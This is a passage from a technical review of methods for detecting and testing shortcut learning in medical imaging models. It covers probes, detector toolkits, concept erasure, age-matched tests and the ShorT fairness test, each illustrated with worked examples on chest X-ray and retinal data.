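They also plotted the directions in which the disease model's representation varied most. Patients did not visibly separate by race or sex, but younger patients clustered with those who had no finding. They found no strong evidence that the model used race, although its effusion scores were distributed slightly differently for Black patients. Plots like these can also miss attributes that the model encodes. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that sensitive attributes formed no clear pattern in such plots even though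 the representations encoded them.

### Encoding beyond what the label explains

Some of what a probe finds may be a by-product of the disease. If effusion is more common in older patients, any model that detects effusion also reveals something about age. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, exclude this part from their definition. Their software toolkit treats a shortcut as present when

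I(E; A | Y) > 0

where E is the representation, A the attribute and Y the label. The left-hand side measures how much the representation reveals about the attribute among patients with the same label. It is zero if, once someone knows the label, the representation is no further help in guessing the attribute.

In the earlier invented example, 200 of 1,000 older patients and 100 of 1,000 younger patients have effusion. Suppose a model's representation is a single number, 1 for patients with effusion and 0 for everyone else. Of the 300 patients with a 1, 67% are older, compared with 47% of the 1,700 patients with a 0. A probe can therefore predict age slightly better than chance. But all patients with the same label have the same number, so the number doesn't help the probe predict age within either label.

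A second number could be 1 for patients with a worn spine, which 70% of older and 20% of younger patients have, whatever their diagnosis. This number would help predict age even among patients with the same label.

| Representation | Age AUC, all patients | Age AUC, same label | Shortcut by this definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.55 | 0.50 | No |
| Effusion and spine | 0.77 | 0.75 | Yes |

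The classifier may still give the spine a weight of zero, and then the second number doesn't affect any prediction. Real models also leave encoded information largely unused. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) could predict sex from representations with an AUC of 0.942. When they removed the part of the representation that a linear model could use to predict sex, the average AUC for ten X-ray findings fell by less than 0.001.

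The definition is also too strict when the attribute is a real risk factor. A model calculates its predictions from the representation, so if the representation contains no information about age among patients with the same label, neither do the predictions, and the model satisfies separation. But the best possible risk score generally violates separation when disease rates differ by age. A model that estimates risk as well as possible will therefore usually have a shortcut by this definition.

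A yes-or-no label also leaves out severity. If older patients with effusion tend to have more fluid, a representation of the amount of fluid will reveal age among patients with the same label, even though it describes only the disease.

The direction of a probe may be more informative than its accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* compares the weights of two linear probes, one for the label and one for the shortcut. The measure is 0 when the weights are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. The researchers trained two small language models to judge whether a text was favourable, using data in which capitalization predicted the label. When 99% of the training examples contained this shortcut, accuracy on texts without it fell from 93.2% to 49.0% in one model and from 91.8% to 60.2% in the other.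 As accuracy fell, the probes in the deeper layers became more aligned. The shortcut was artificial, so this is only weak evidence about sensitive attributes in medical images.

### Agreement among thirteen detectors

Cajas and colleagues approximate their formula by running many tests, which they call detectors, and counting how many give a positive result. One detector is a probe. Others cluster patients with similar representations or compare the groups on one number in the representation at a time. Some use demographic parity or equalized odds, which measure the fairness of predictions rather than whether the model encodes the attribute, so the count mixes evidence for different claims.

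Cajas and colleagues applied 13 detectors to seven models on 2,000 X-rays from CheXpert and to four models on about 1,500 from MIMIC-CXR. They also ran detectors on artificial null data, in which the groups did not differ. Three detectors still reported a difference every time: one that looks for a direction separating the groups, one that looks for small sets of numbers that reveal the attribute, and the test of demographic parity. They advise using adjusted counts that leave out these three detectors.

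A fourth, frequency-based detector fired on all the null data when the representations had 512 numbers. The adjusted counts still include it, although RAD-DINO, one of the X-ray models, uses representations of 768 numbers. The last column of the table also leaves it out. The ranges cover the different models.

| Collection and attribute | All 13 detectors | Without three | Without four |
|---|---|---|---|
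| CheXpert, sex | 6–8 | 3–5 of 10 | 2–4 of 9 |
| CheXpert, age or race | 6–7 | 3–4 of 10 | 2–3 of 9 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 5–6 | 2–4 of 10 | 1–4 of 9 |
| MIMIC-CXR, age or race | 5 | 2–3 of 10 | 1–3 of 9 |

For MIMIC-CXR, Cajas and colleagues give adjusted ranges of 2–3 detectors for sex and 2 for age and race. Their detailed results show one more detector for each attribute in the MedSigLIP model, which the table includes. Without the fourth detector, only a clustering method still flags age and race in three of the four MIMIC-CXR models.

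When the researchers required at least seven of the 12 detectors to fire, they got no false alarms on the null data. No MIMIC-CXR count in the table reaches seven. But null data are an imperfect guide to real images. A geometric detector fired on all null data with 256 or more numbers, yet never in the main tests on X-rays.

Across 13 detectors and 11 combinations of model and collection, all 143 verdicts on age match those on race. Cajas and colleagues do not conclude that models encode the two attributes in the same way, because each detector reduces a measurement to yes or no, which can hide real differences. The verdicts therefore do not show how the encoding of age differs from that of race. Some detectors may also respond more to the data or the model than to the attribute.

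### A probe that missed race

The toolkit's probe flagged sex in nine of the 11 combinations but never flagged age or race. Cajas and colleagues infer that the models encode race in a weaker or nonlinear form, and warn that an audit based on linear probes could miss it.

Other results suggest that the problem was this particular probe. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained linear probes on CheXpert images from 15,000 patients. Across three models, the probes reached AUCs of 0.68 to 0.78 for race and 0.78 to 0.90 for age. In a separate comparison using two of the models, a nonlinear probe did not do meaningfully better on race than a linear one (0.68 against 0.70 in one model and 0.80 for both in the other). Kim and colleagues used linear probes to distinguish Black from white patients on MIMIC-CXR, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.90.

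The toolkit's cut-off may explain the difference. According to MIT Critical Data's *Probes API*, the probe by default flags an attribute only if its macro F1 score is above 0.7. This is the average of one score for each group:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of group members the probe identifies, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of other patients it wrongly assigns to the group.

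Suppose a probe classifies 72% of each group correctly. With 500 patients in each group, both F1 scores are 0.72 and the toolkit flags the attribute. With 800 patients in one group and 200 in the other, the scores are 0.80 and 0.51, which average 0.66, and the toolkit doesn't flag it. The probe distinguishes the groups equally well in both cases. An AUC would not change with group size.

The toolkit's probe also does not test the formal definition. MIT Critical Data's *Probe-based Detection* describes the probe as predicting the attribute from the representation without taking the label into account. Cajas and colleagues came closer to testing the definition by repeating their analysis among patients with the same diagnosis. Among CheXpert patients with no finding, only one detector flagged sex, and it was one of the three that always raised a flag on null data. The same analysis of MIMIC-CXR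 produced five flags. Cajas and colleagues attribute the difference to the hospitals and their patients, but the CheXpert group contained only 259 X-rays, so the detectors may have had too little data.

### What an encoding result supports

A probe AUC well above the lower benchmark shows that the attribute is available to any classifier trained on the representation, including one for a different disease. This is a good reason to test whether the predictions rely on the attribute, but it is not evidence that they do, and models that encode an attribute equally well can differ in fairness. Positive results are also common. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that disease models for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images all encoded demographic attributes.

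A negative result can be more useful, because a model cannot use information that its representation lacks. But it is only as good as the probe. There are three signs of a bad one:

- The researchers give no baseline. A race AUC of 0.78 looks impressive beside 0.5, but much less so beside the 0.67 to 0.75 that Glocker and colleagues obtained from random weights.
- They have not tried the probe on null data. A simple way to do so is to shuffle the attribute among the patients and train the probe again. The AUC on new patients should then be close to 0.5.
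- The probe is too weak to find the attribute. It may have too few patients, a cut-off that penalizes small groups, or a form that is too simple, since age can partly survive the removal of everything a linear probe can read. If a network trained directly on the attribute succeeds where the probe fails, the researchers should try a larger sample and a nonlinear probe before they conclude that the model does not encode it.

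## Testing whether predictions rely on the attribute

A probe can show that a disease model encodes age, but not that its predictions depend on age. To test reliance, researchers alter the representation and check whether the predictions change. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed doing this for language models by removing a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the representation and measuring how the model's output changes. The removal step is called erasure.

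### How erasure works

Sharma erases age and sex from medical image models in four steps:

1. Average the representations of patients aged 60 or over, do the same for younger patients, and subtract one average from the other. The result is the age direction.
2. Find the sex direction in the same way, and adjust the two directions so that they are at right angles.
3. Subtract from each patient's representation the part that lies along either direction.
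4. Train a new disease classifier on what remains.

For a single direction d of length 1, step 3 turns a representation x into

x̃ = x − (d · x) d

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, which average (5, 4) in older patients and (2, 0) in younger ones. The difference is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) once scaled to length 1. Erasing the component along this direction leaves both groups with an average of (1.28, −0.96). *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that when two groups have equal averages, no linear classifier can predict the group with a lower expected loss than a constant guess. LEACE, a popular method, makes the averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible.

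The erasure cost is the resulting change in AUC for the disease:

Δ = AUC after erasure − AUC before erasure

It is negative when erasure makes the classifier worse.

### Why a fall in accuracy is ambiguous

Sharma points out that a fall in AUC has two possible explanations, though researchers usually take it as evidence of a shortcut. The classifier may have used age to guess the disease, for instance by treating older-looking retinas as glaucomatous, which Sharma calls a shortcut. Or the disease may look like ageing, which Sharma calls an overlap. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, so erasing age could also erase signs of glaucoma.

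Using data from a Boston hospital, Kim and colleagues erased 24 patient characteristics, one at a time, from models that detect ten X-ray findings. Race was easier to predict from the models' representations than heart failure (AUCs of 0.83 and 0.77), but erasing race lowered performance by only 0.0015 on average, while erasing heart failure lowered it by 0.018. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding explained about half of the variation in these drops. A model might use heart failure to guess effusion, which heart failure often causes, or the two conditions might look alike on an X-ray. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the drop in performance as a measure of association, not as proof that a model relies on the characteristic.

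There is a further complication, because the age direction can contain part of the disease. If older patients are ill more often, the average older patient differs from the average younger one partly because more of the older patients are ill. Rearranging a formula from He and colleagues gives

mean(older) − mean(younger) = D + (p_older − p_younger) × (mean(ill) − mean(healthy))

where p is the share of a group that has the disease and D is the part of the difference that exists among patients with the same diagnosis. Erasing the whole difference therefore removes some of the contrast between ill and healthy patients.

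He and colleagues measured the damage on chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The diagnosis was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of the others. Ordinary erasure of the tube lowered a linear classifier's AUC from 0.907 to 0.731, but erasing only the tube-related differences among patients with the same diagnosis lowered it to 0.865. Ordinary erasure also reduced the AUC from 0.886 to 0.808 among images without a tube, so some of the loss was unrelated to tubes. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a related problem in text models. A feature of the main task was correlated with a concept, so a probe seemed to find the concept in a representation that did not contain it.

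### Comparing patients of the same age and sex

Sharma separates shortcuts from overlaps by comparing ill and healthy patients of the same age and sex. Age and sex say almost nothing about who is ill in such a sample, so a classifier cannot gain by guessing from them. An overlap would remain, because it lies in the appearance of the disease. The test has five steps:

1. Take the positive cases in random order and pair each with a negative case of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Use each case only once.
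2. Train a new classifier on the pairs, erase age and sex, and record the change in AUC.
3. Give each patient the age and sex of another, randomly chosen patient, and erase the directions that result. Repeat this 20 times. The average change shows what it costs to remove any two directions.
4. Subtract this average from the change in step 2 to get the excess cost E.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with 20 random pairings, average the values of E, and count how many are negative.

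If real erasure lowers the AUC by 0.010 and shuffled erasure lowers it by 0.008, then E is −0.002. The verdict depends on the average and the count:

- Overlap: E is negative in at least 18 of the 20 pairings, and its average is at least 0.001 in size.
- Shortcut: erasure has a significant cost among all patients, but after matching the average E is zero or positive, or E is negative in at most 10 pairings.
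- Inconclusive: E is negative in 11 to 17 pairings.

Sharma also does not count any excess smaller than 0.005 as an overlap, because of checks described below. The pairings reuse the same patients, so the count measures how stable a result is, not its statistical significance.

### Results for eyes and chests

Sharma tested three models on each of four tasks, for a total of 12 settings. Two tasks were detecting glaucoma, one in PAPILA (420 eyes) and one in ODIR-5K (6,713 eyes). The other two were detecting an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and detecting effusion, both in the chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Each range in the table covers the three models, and negative numbers are losses of AUC.

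| Task | Change in AUC, all patients | Average excess, matched on age | Average excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | −0.090 to −0.032 | +0.003 to +0.017 | Not run |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | −0.022 to −0.008 | −0.008 to +0.001 | −0.0009 to +0.0005 |
| Cardiomegaly | −0.026 to −0.016 | −0.008 to −0.002 | −0.0002 to +0.0005 |
| Effusion | −0.022 to −0.013 | −0.0004 to +0.0003 | −0.0004 to +0.0004 |

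Erasure alone would have flagged all 12 settings, since each performance loss was larger than the loss from erasing shuffled ages and sexes. After matching on age, four settings still looked like overlaps: all three models for cardiomegaly, and RETFound, a model trained on retinal images, on ODIR-5K. Matching on sex as well removed the remaining loss in all four while keeping almost every pair. Sharma concludes that these models used sex as a shortcut, and that an audit matching only on age would have attributed the loss to biology.

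The shuffled control and the repeated pairings both changed which settings were flagged. Age matching without the control flagged six settings, including two for effusion, where erasure reduced performance no more than removing any two directions would. A single pairing with the control flagged only two settings because it missed small but consistent residuals. The control mattered most in the early layers of a network. In one of them, erasing age and sex after matching reduced performance by 0.023, but erasing shuffled attributes reduced it by 0.024, so the drop was not evidence of a strong overlap.

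Sharma's summary says that every cost is best explained as a shortcut, which is slightly stronger than the rule supports. After matching on age and sex, E was negative in 12 of 20 pairings for one cardiomegaly model and in 17 of 20 for one effusion model. Both counts are in the inconclusive range, though both averages were below 0.001 in absolute value.

The PAPILA result is the least precise. Only 79 of the 87 eyes with glaucoma had a match of similar age, too few to match by sex as well. RETFound's excess varied from −0.006 to +0.041 between pairings, so a small overlap could easily go unnoticed. On the matched eyes, age and sex alone did no better than guessing, but the models' AUCs were still 0.72 to 0.80, so the models do detect more than age.

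### Checking the test on known answers

A test that finds no overlaps is informative only if it would have detected an overlap had there been one. Sharma therefore altered real data so that the right answer was known.

Sharma first checked whether a stronger link between glaucoma and age would cause false alarms. The test kept all 316 glaucoma eyes in ODIR-5K and added 2,500 healthy ones, chosen either at random or with a preference for younger people. Favoring younger people widened the age gap between the glaucoma and healthy groups from 5.3 to 9.3 years. RETFound's performance drop from erasing age rose from 0.030 to 0.058 among all patients, but the excess drop after age matching barely changed (−0.006 and −0.005) because matching had removed the added confounding.

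Sharma then introduced an overlap between disease and age by shifting the representations of diseased cases along the age direction, so that these cases looked older whatever the patient's age. The table shows results for RETFound on glaucoma and for DINOv2-L, a general-purpose model, on cardiomegaly.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Glaucoma: all patients | Glaucoma: excess | Cardiomegaly: all patients | Cardiomegaly: excess |
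|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.022 | +0.001 | −0.023 | 0.000 |
| 0.25 | −0.081 | −0.004 | −0.048 | −0.010 |
| 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.007 | −0.075 | −0.024 |

The excess grew with the shift, as expected, but it captured only a small part of the overlap because the new classifier can rebuild much of the erased signal from correlated parts of the representation. This makes the glaucoma results weaker than they look. The smaller shift added 0.059 to the cost among all patients but only about 0.005 to the excess, so an overlap large enough to explain RETFound's entire real cost of 0.022 might produce no detectable excess. The test was more sensitive on the X-rays, where an added cost of 0.025 produced an excess of 0.010.

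The test did not detect a different kind of planted overlap. When Sharma defined the disease by a patient's position along the age direction, RETFound's excess was +0.001.

The test also produced false positives. Sharma invented diseases whose labels depended partly on the patient's true age, which is a pure shortcut, and tried six versions in each of two models. The test wrongly reported an overlap for three of the six in DINOv2, with excesses of up to 0.005, and for none in RETFound. It produced no false positives in 12 attempts with invented diseases that had no link to age or sex. The test therefore can't distinguish a real overlap from a false positive when the excess is 0.005 or less, and 0.005 is more than half of the smallest drop caused by erasure in the 12 settings (0.008).

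### What linear erasure leaves behind

After erasure, linear probes could not distinguish older from younger patients in the retinal data, but a small neural network could. For RETFound on ODIR-5K, the network's AUC for age was 0.722 before erasure, 0.715 after Sharma's method and 0.721 after LEACE. On PAPILA, the network's AUC after erasure was still between 0.60 and 0.80, depending on the model and the method. Askari and Golnari found the same for sex in chest X-rays. A small network predicted sex from RAD-DINO's representations with an AUC of 0.998 before LEACE and 0.994 afterwards.

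Linear erasure is a reasonable test for a linear disease classifier, which cannot use information that a linear probe cannot detect. But it is a weak test of a hospital's model that adds several more layers on top of the representation. Sharma's method is incomplete even for linear classifiers, because it removes only the difference between patients above and below 60. After it was applied on PAPILA, a linear probe could still explain 9% to 19% of the variation in exact age. LEACE removed this remaining information and lowered AUC more, by 0.054 to 0.124.

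*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used a stronger method to erase gender from representations of short biographies. Three kinds of nonlinear classifier then predicted gender correctly only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more often than always guessing the more common gender would. The same classifiers still identified the person's profession 73% to 75% of the time.

### Testing with scores alone

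A hospital that buys a model may see only its scores. Sharma offers two statistics for this case:

ρ = rank correlation between score and age among patients without the disease

D = AUC among all patients − AUC among age-matched patients

A positive ρ means that older healthy patients tend to get higher disease scores. This correlation was 0.26 to 0.30 on PAPILA, 0.07 to 0.11 on ODIR-5K and 0.16 to 0.27 on the X-rays. D measures how much of the AUC comes from age differences between ill and healthy patients.

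Whenever the image leaves some doubt about the diagnosis, a real link between age and disease can explain such a correlation even among people who do not have the disease, though Sharma argues that it cannot. In the earlier example of the faint shadow, the correct estimate of risk was higher for an older patient than for a younger one. Healthy patients with the shadow would get the same estimates, so even a perfect estimate would rise with age among the healthy.

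For an ophthalmologist's review, Sharma selected the ten healthy PAPILA eyes with the highest glaucoma scores from RETFound and the ten with the lowest. The high-scoring group was 15 years older on average. The cup-to-disc ratio, which measures the hollow in the optic disc that glaucoma enlarges, was about the same in both groups (0.35 and 0.37). The high-scoring images were also of poorer quality, so age may not fully explain the difference in scores.

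The two statistics also showed a change that the usual performance measure did not. Sharma fine-tuned RETFound three times on each dataset by further training its last few layers on the glaucoma task.

| | AUC, all eyes | ρ in eyes without glaucoma | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, before | 0.826 | 0.26 | 0.042 |
| PAPILA, after | 0.827 to 0.837 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.097 to 0.111 |
| ODIR-5K, before | 0.827 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
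| ODIR-5K, after | 0.910 to 0.912 | 0.15 | 0.011 |

On PAPILA, the AUC hardly changed, while the correlation with age in healthy eyes nearly doubled. Subtracting D from the AUC gives the AUC among eyes of similar age, which fell from 0.78 to between 0.72 and 0.74. The model had become worse at telling glaucoma from health, but its greater reliance on age kept the overall AUC about the same. On ODIR-5K, the model did become better at telling them apart, since the improvement held among eyes of similar age. ODIR-5K is larger than PAPILA and its glaucoma labels are less closely tied to age, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

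### What a verdict of "shortcut" means

Sharma's definition counts any use of the association between age and disease as a shortcut, whatever the source of that association. A model that estimated risk correctly in the faint shadow example would fail the test, because erasing age would lower its AUC among all patients but not among patients of the same age.

The test therefore gives the same result in very different situations. In PAPILA, the age gap comes from recruitment, so a model that learns it will probably make wrong predictions for patients elsewhere. In the X-ray collection, at least part of the association between age and effusion may reflect a real difference in risk. Whether a model should be allowed to use a real risk factor depends on the causal path and the purpose of the prediction.

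Even evidence of reliance needs support from elsewhere, because He and colleagues found disease signal in erased directions. In a representation of ten numbers, for example, the first might be 1 for patients with effusion and 0 for everyone else, while the other nine vary at random. If 20% of older and 10% of younger patients have effusion, the first number averages 0.2 in the older group and 0.1 in the younger. With enough patients, the other averages hardly differ, so the age direction lies almost entirely along the first number, and erasing it destroys nearly all the information about effusion. Shuffled ages give a random direction, and erasing that does little harm to predictions of effusion. Among matched pairs, about half of each age group is ill, so the real age direction is random too, and erasing it does hardly more harm than erasing a shuffled one. Sharma interprets excess harm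 that nearly disappears after matching as a sign of a shortcut, although the model in this example used only the disease.

Something like this may have happened with cataract, which Sharma presents as an age-related disease without a shortcut. Erasing age and sex lowered AUC by a statistically significant 0.010 to 0.012 among all patients and by essentially nothing after matching, and the same pattern counts as a shortcut for glaucoma. Sharma concludes otherwise for cataract because the models' AUCs stayed at about 0.96 on matched eyes. That is good evidence that the models recognize cataract itself, but it doesn't come from the erasure test.

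The correlation among healthy patients helps to separate the two cases. It would be about zero in the example with ten numbers, because a healthy patient's score there is unrelated to age. It was positive in all 12 real settings, and clearly so on PAPILA and the X-rays. An overlap could also make healthy older patients look ill, but the matched test detected none, though it could have missed a small one. Together, the two results make it likely that these models rely on age, with the strongest evidence on PAPILA, but they do not show that the reliance is illegitimate.

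### Locating reliance in the image

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* introduced OSCAR, a method that looks for reliance in regions of the image instead of directions in the representation. It compares three models: the audited model, a model trained for the same task on data balanced by the attribute, and a model trained to predict the attribute. Standard software estimates how much each region contributed to each model's prediction. For each model, OSCAR ranks the regions within every image by contribution and takes each region's median rank across the dataset. It then calculates a partial correlation, which measures how similar the audited model's ranking is to the attribute model's after controlling for the balanced model's ranking.

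The researchers tested OSCAR on deliberately biased models. In one chest X-ray training set, all but 50 of 10,000 images showed either a woman with effusion or a man without it. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92 on these X-rays and fell towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced. The shared regions were mainly in the lower part of the face for hair colour in celebrity portraits, but were spread widely on the X-rays.

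These experiments also show that a model can rely on an attribute even when erasing it has little effect on predictions. One of the biased X-ray models classified only 26% of images correctly in its worst combination of sex and diagnosis, so it clearly relied on sex. But its predictions barely changed when the researchers removed the direction that a linear probe used to predict sex. They suggest that the information about sex was spread over many directions.

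OSCAR assumes that the estimated contributions are accurate and that the images are aligned, so that each region shows the same part of the body in every patient. It also uses the balanced model as a reference, although this model may have its own shortcuts. Two models can rely on the same region for different reasons, so a high correlation is indirect evidence. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) add in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that a ranking for the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images, so they group images with similar patterns instead.

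Like the matched test, OSCAR can make a model's correct use of a real risk factor look like a shortcut. In data balanced by sex, effusion is equally common in men and women, so the reference model would not learn a difference in risk even if one exists among the hospital's patients.

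## Testing whether encoding the attribute makes the model unfair

A model can rely on age and still have the same error rates in every age group, so showing that it relies on age doesn't show that it is unfair. To test for unfairness directly, Brown and colleagues train many versions of a disease model that encode age to different degrees, and check whether error rates become less equal as the encoding gets stronger. They call the method Shortcut Testing (ShorT) and pair it with a new definition of a shortcut.

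### A definition with two conditions

Earlier tests assumed that every effect of a sensitive attribute on a model's predictions was spurious. That assumption is reasonable for a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, but not for age, which may itself change the risk of disease. Brown and colleagues instead treat an attribute's effect as the sum of a biological effect that may improve predictions and a shortcut effect that may do harm. They define shortcut learning as an effect of the attribute that affects fairness without considerably improving performance, as the user defines it.

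Under this definition, a model may use age if that makes its predictions considerably better, or if fairness doesn't change. The user has to decide how large an improvement counts as considerable and which fairness criterion to apply. Brown and colleagues chose separation for age. They considered independence inappropriate because age may be causally linked to many findings on a chest X-ray.

An attribute can therefore be a shortcut even if it has a real causal link to the disease. Ageing may raise the risk of effusion, but by a different amount at the hospital that adopts the model than in the training data. Or the model may give age too much weight and the lungs too little, which Brown and colleagues compare to stereotyping. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes Brown and colleagues' definition as covering only attributes that act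 as confounders, but their definition is broader. Brown and colleagues keep the older view for attributes that have no known link to the disease or that are social constructs. They say any use of these attributes is likely to be a shortcut, and independence may be the better criterion.

### How ShorT works

For age and effusion, the test has six steps:

1. Add a second output, or head, to the disease model. It predicts age from the same internal representation that the disease head uses.
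2. Choose how the age head affects training. A network learns by adjusting its weights in the direction that reduces its errors, called the gradient. With a positive gradient scale, the age head pushes the shared part of the network to encode age more strongly. With a scale of zero, it has no influence. With a negative scale, called gradient reversal, it pushes the shared part to make age harder to predict.
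3. Train five models, each from a different random seed, at each of 25 scales between −0.1 and +0.1. This gives 125 models.
4. Probe each model for age. The linear probe's average error in years measures the encoding.
5. Measure each model's AUC for effusion and its separation.
6. Discard models with an AUC below 0.8. Among the rest, calculate the rank correlation between age error and separation. It is 1 if both put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

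If encoding makes models unfair, the expected sign of its correlation with separation depends on how the tester measures it. A large age error means weak encoding, so separation should fall as the error rises, and the correlation should be negative. For a binary attribute such as race, the tester uses the probe's AUC. A large AUC means strong encoding, so the correlation should be positive.

Two benchmarks show how much the encoding of age could vary. Guessing the average age for every patient gives an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age has an error of 6.4 years. Ordinary effusion models had an error of 11.9 years. Gradient scaling produced models with errors throughout the range between the two benchmarks.

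### A separation measure for continuous age

Brown and colleagues did not want to divide patients into arbitrary age groups, so they fitted two curves to each model's yes-or-no predictions. One describes how the true positive rate changes with age, and the other does the same for the false positive rate:

log(TPR / (1 − TPR)) = b₀ + b₁ × age

log(FPR / (1 − FPR)) = c₀ + c₁ × age

The separation coefficient is the average size of the two slopes:

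s = (|b₁| + |c₁|) / 2

The coefficient s is zero when neither rate changes with age. The change over Δa years is e^(s × Δa) − 1, so a coefficient of 0.01 means a 10.5% change per decade, and 0.02 means 22.1%.

Brown and colleagues describe these percentages as approximate changes in performance, but they are changes in odds. A coefficient of 0.0384 corresponds to a 47% increase in the odds per decade of age. If a model detects 80% of effusions at one age, the odds of detection are 4:1, and a 47% increase in those odds raises the true positive rate to 85%. The same increase would raise a false positive rate of 10% to 14%. A "47% disparity" can therefore be a difference of four or five percentage points.

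The coefficient also doesn't show whether older or younger patients are worse off, or which of the two error rates differs. It can miss a model that does worst on middle-aged patients, because each curve can only rise or only fall with age.

### Effusion and age

Brown and colleagues ran the test on the US National Institutes of Health collection of chest X-rays and on two altered versions of it. To make the biased version, they were more likely to drop older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. To make the balanced version, they dropped patients so that those with and without effusion had nearly the same average age. The table gives AUC and separation for ordinary models without an age head.

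| Training data | Average age, with / without effusion | AUC | Separation | Odds change per decade | Correlation of age error and separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 / 48.2 | 0.882 | 0.011 | 12% | −0.224 (p = 0.016) |
| Biased | 55.8 / 44.6 | 0.901 | 0.040 | 49% | −0.668 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | 50.1 / 50.0 | 0.883 | 0.002 | 2% | 0.116 (p = 0.22) |

The test behaved as intended. Strengthening the link between age and effusion made the correlation much stronger, and removing the link eliminated the correlation. Brown and colleagues report in their supplement that the biased models' higher AUC appeared only on test data with the same bias, and that these models did worse on the other two versions. Gradient reversal roughly halved their separation with only a slight loss of AUC, so it reduced the unfairness but did not remove it.

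The researchers then compared models that encoded age equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The 24 models trained on balanced data had an average separation of 0.0016, or 1.6% per decade. The 43 trained on biased data averaged 24 times as much, 0.0384, or 47% per decade. Separation depended on how useful age was for predicting effusion in the training data, which is strong evidence against using a probe to judge fairness.

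Results for two other labels were mixed. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, unfairness did not depend on age encoding in the original data. For "abnormal", which covers any finding, the correlation was significant but in the opposite direction, so models that encoded age better were fairer. Brown and colleagues suggest that these models made too little use of age. A correlation therefore indicates shortcut learning only if it is significant and unfairness increases as age encoding improves.

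### Race and an enlarged heart

For race, Brown and colleagues used CheXpert and models that detect cardiomegaly. The label was positive for 19.8% of Black patients' X-rays and 11.5% of white patients'. They measured unfairness by equalized odds and encoding by the probe's AUC for race. The correlation between unfairness and encoding was 0.469 (p < 0.001), so models that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair.

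The cardiomegaly results also support the second condition of the definition. There was no apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and some models were fairer than the ordinary one while performing just as well, so whatever the models gained from encoding race was not needed for accuracy. Cardiomegaly is therefore a clearer case than effusion in the original data, where models with weaker age encoding were slightly fairer but also less accurate.

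### Acne and age

The last experiment used a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other conditions, a far larger age gap than for effusion. The model encoded age strongly, with an error of 9.6 years, between the benchmarks of 7.3 and 13.3. It missed acne more often in older patients, and its separation was between 0.058 and 0.076.

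Brown and colleagues give the top of this range as a 53% difference per decade. They calculated that figure as a decrease, 1 − e^(−0.755), but calculated the effusion figures as increases. As an increase, the 53% would be 113%, so the odds more than double with each decade.

The usual warning signs were all present: age correlated strongly with the label, the model strongly encoded age, and the disparity was large. Yet the correlation between age error and separation was only −0.177 and not significant (p = 0.075). Brown and colleagues conclude that age encoding is probably not the main source of the disparity. They list other possible causes of such disparities, which removing age information would not fix. A condition may look different in some patients, with too few examples for the model to learn from, or one group may have worse labels or images.

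### How much accuracy justifies using age

The correlation tests only whether encoding affects fairness. The AUC cut-off takes performance into account by excluding poor models, but it doesn't measure how much age helps the others perform. Brown and colleagues call the 0.8 cut-off arbitrary, and they lowered it to 0.7 for atelectasis and "abnormal" because ordinary models did less well on those labels.

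In an extension of the earlier effusion example, 200 of 1,000 older patients and 100 of 1,000 younger patients have effusion. A faint shadow appears in 80% of patients with effusion and 20% of those without. The hospital flags anyone whose estimated risk is above 40%.

| What the model uses | AUC for age | AUC for effusion | Effusions caught, older / younger | False alarms, older / younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
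| Shadow and age | 1.00 | 0.83 | 80% / 0% | 20% / 0% |
| Shadow only | 0.53 | 0.80 | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% |
| Shadow, with every trace of age removed | 0.50 | 0.76 | 65% / 80% | 16% / 20% |

For patients with a shadow, the first model gives the correct risks from before, 50% if they are older and 31% if they are younger, so it flags only the older ones. The second model gives them all 41% and flags them all. Age encoding and unfairness are both higher in the first model, which would count as a shortcut under ShorT. Under the definition, however, the answer depends on whether a gain of 0.03 in AUC is considerable. The correlation can't be used to decide this, because both models pass the cut-off.

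The same problem affects the main result for effusion. In the original data, Brown and colleagues found that weaker encoding reduced accuracy somewhat, but they did not say how large a loss would have justified using age. Their finding of shortcut learning therefore depends on an unstated judgement about performance as well as the effect of encoding on fairness. Anyone who uses the test should set the acceptable loss in advance and report AUC alongside separation at each level of encoding.

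ShorT's main experiments used training and test patients from the same distribution, so the proof by Jones and colleagues implies that we should expect some loss.

### When less encoding makes a model less fair

The third row of the table is the most surprising. The shadow alone reveals a little about age because more older patients are ill, and 320 older patients have a shadow compared with 260 younger ones. A model that encodes no age at all must flag equal numbers of older and younger patients, for instance by ignoring 60 of the older patients' shadows at random, and it then misses more of the older patients' effusions.

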